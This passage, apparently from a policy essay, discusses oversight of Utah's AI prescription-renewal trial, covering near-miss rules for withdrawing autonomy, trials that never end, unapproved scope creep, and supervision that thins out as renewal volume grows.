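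The rule for withdrawing autonomy should also cover near misses. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that Smith told his board in March he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". A clinic can act sooner by also restoring full checking when a pharmacist catches a renewal that could have put a patient in hospital.

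### Trials that never end and trials that expand by themselves

A trial can continue long after it has stopped producing useful evidence, because nobody is responsible for ending it and whoever expands the deployment will be blamed if something goes wrong. Daher and colleagues warn that companies' "safe constraints" can become permanent limits. The signs are a missing decision date, a threshold that rises each time the system meets it, and reviewers who keep catching planted errors but haven't found a real one for months. Utah's overcautious escalations could also become permanent if nobody reviews them.

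A trial can progress slowly without being stuck. Doctronic's system may still be in its first phase because it hasn't met its benchmarks, or because some groups of drugs haven't reached 250 renewals. Publishing the number of renewals for each group would help distinguish these explanations. A fixed term for the trial also helps if extending it requires a new decision, because officials can then weigh the drawbacks of another few months against the chance of learning something that would change their minds.

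The opposite failure is expansion that nobody approves, the scope creep that Mello also warns about in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Each change seems too small to need a meeting, such as adding a few drugs or a second clinic, or running a new model under the old approval. Reviewers who already check for accumulated permissions can find these changes by also checking which cases the system handles and which software version it runs.

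Both failures can happen in the same trial. Suppose a doctor spends eight hours a day approving every renewal, and the volume grows from 50 a day to 2,000. The trial is officially at the same stage, because a doctor still approves everything. But the time for each renewal has fallen from almost ten minutes to 14 seconds, so the system now works with very little supervision even though nobody decided to reduce it.
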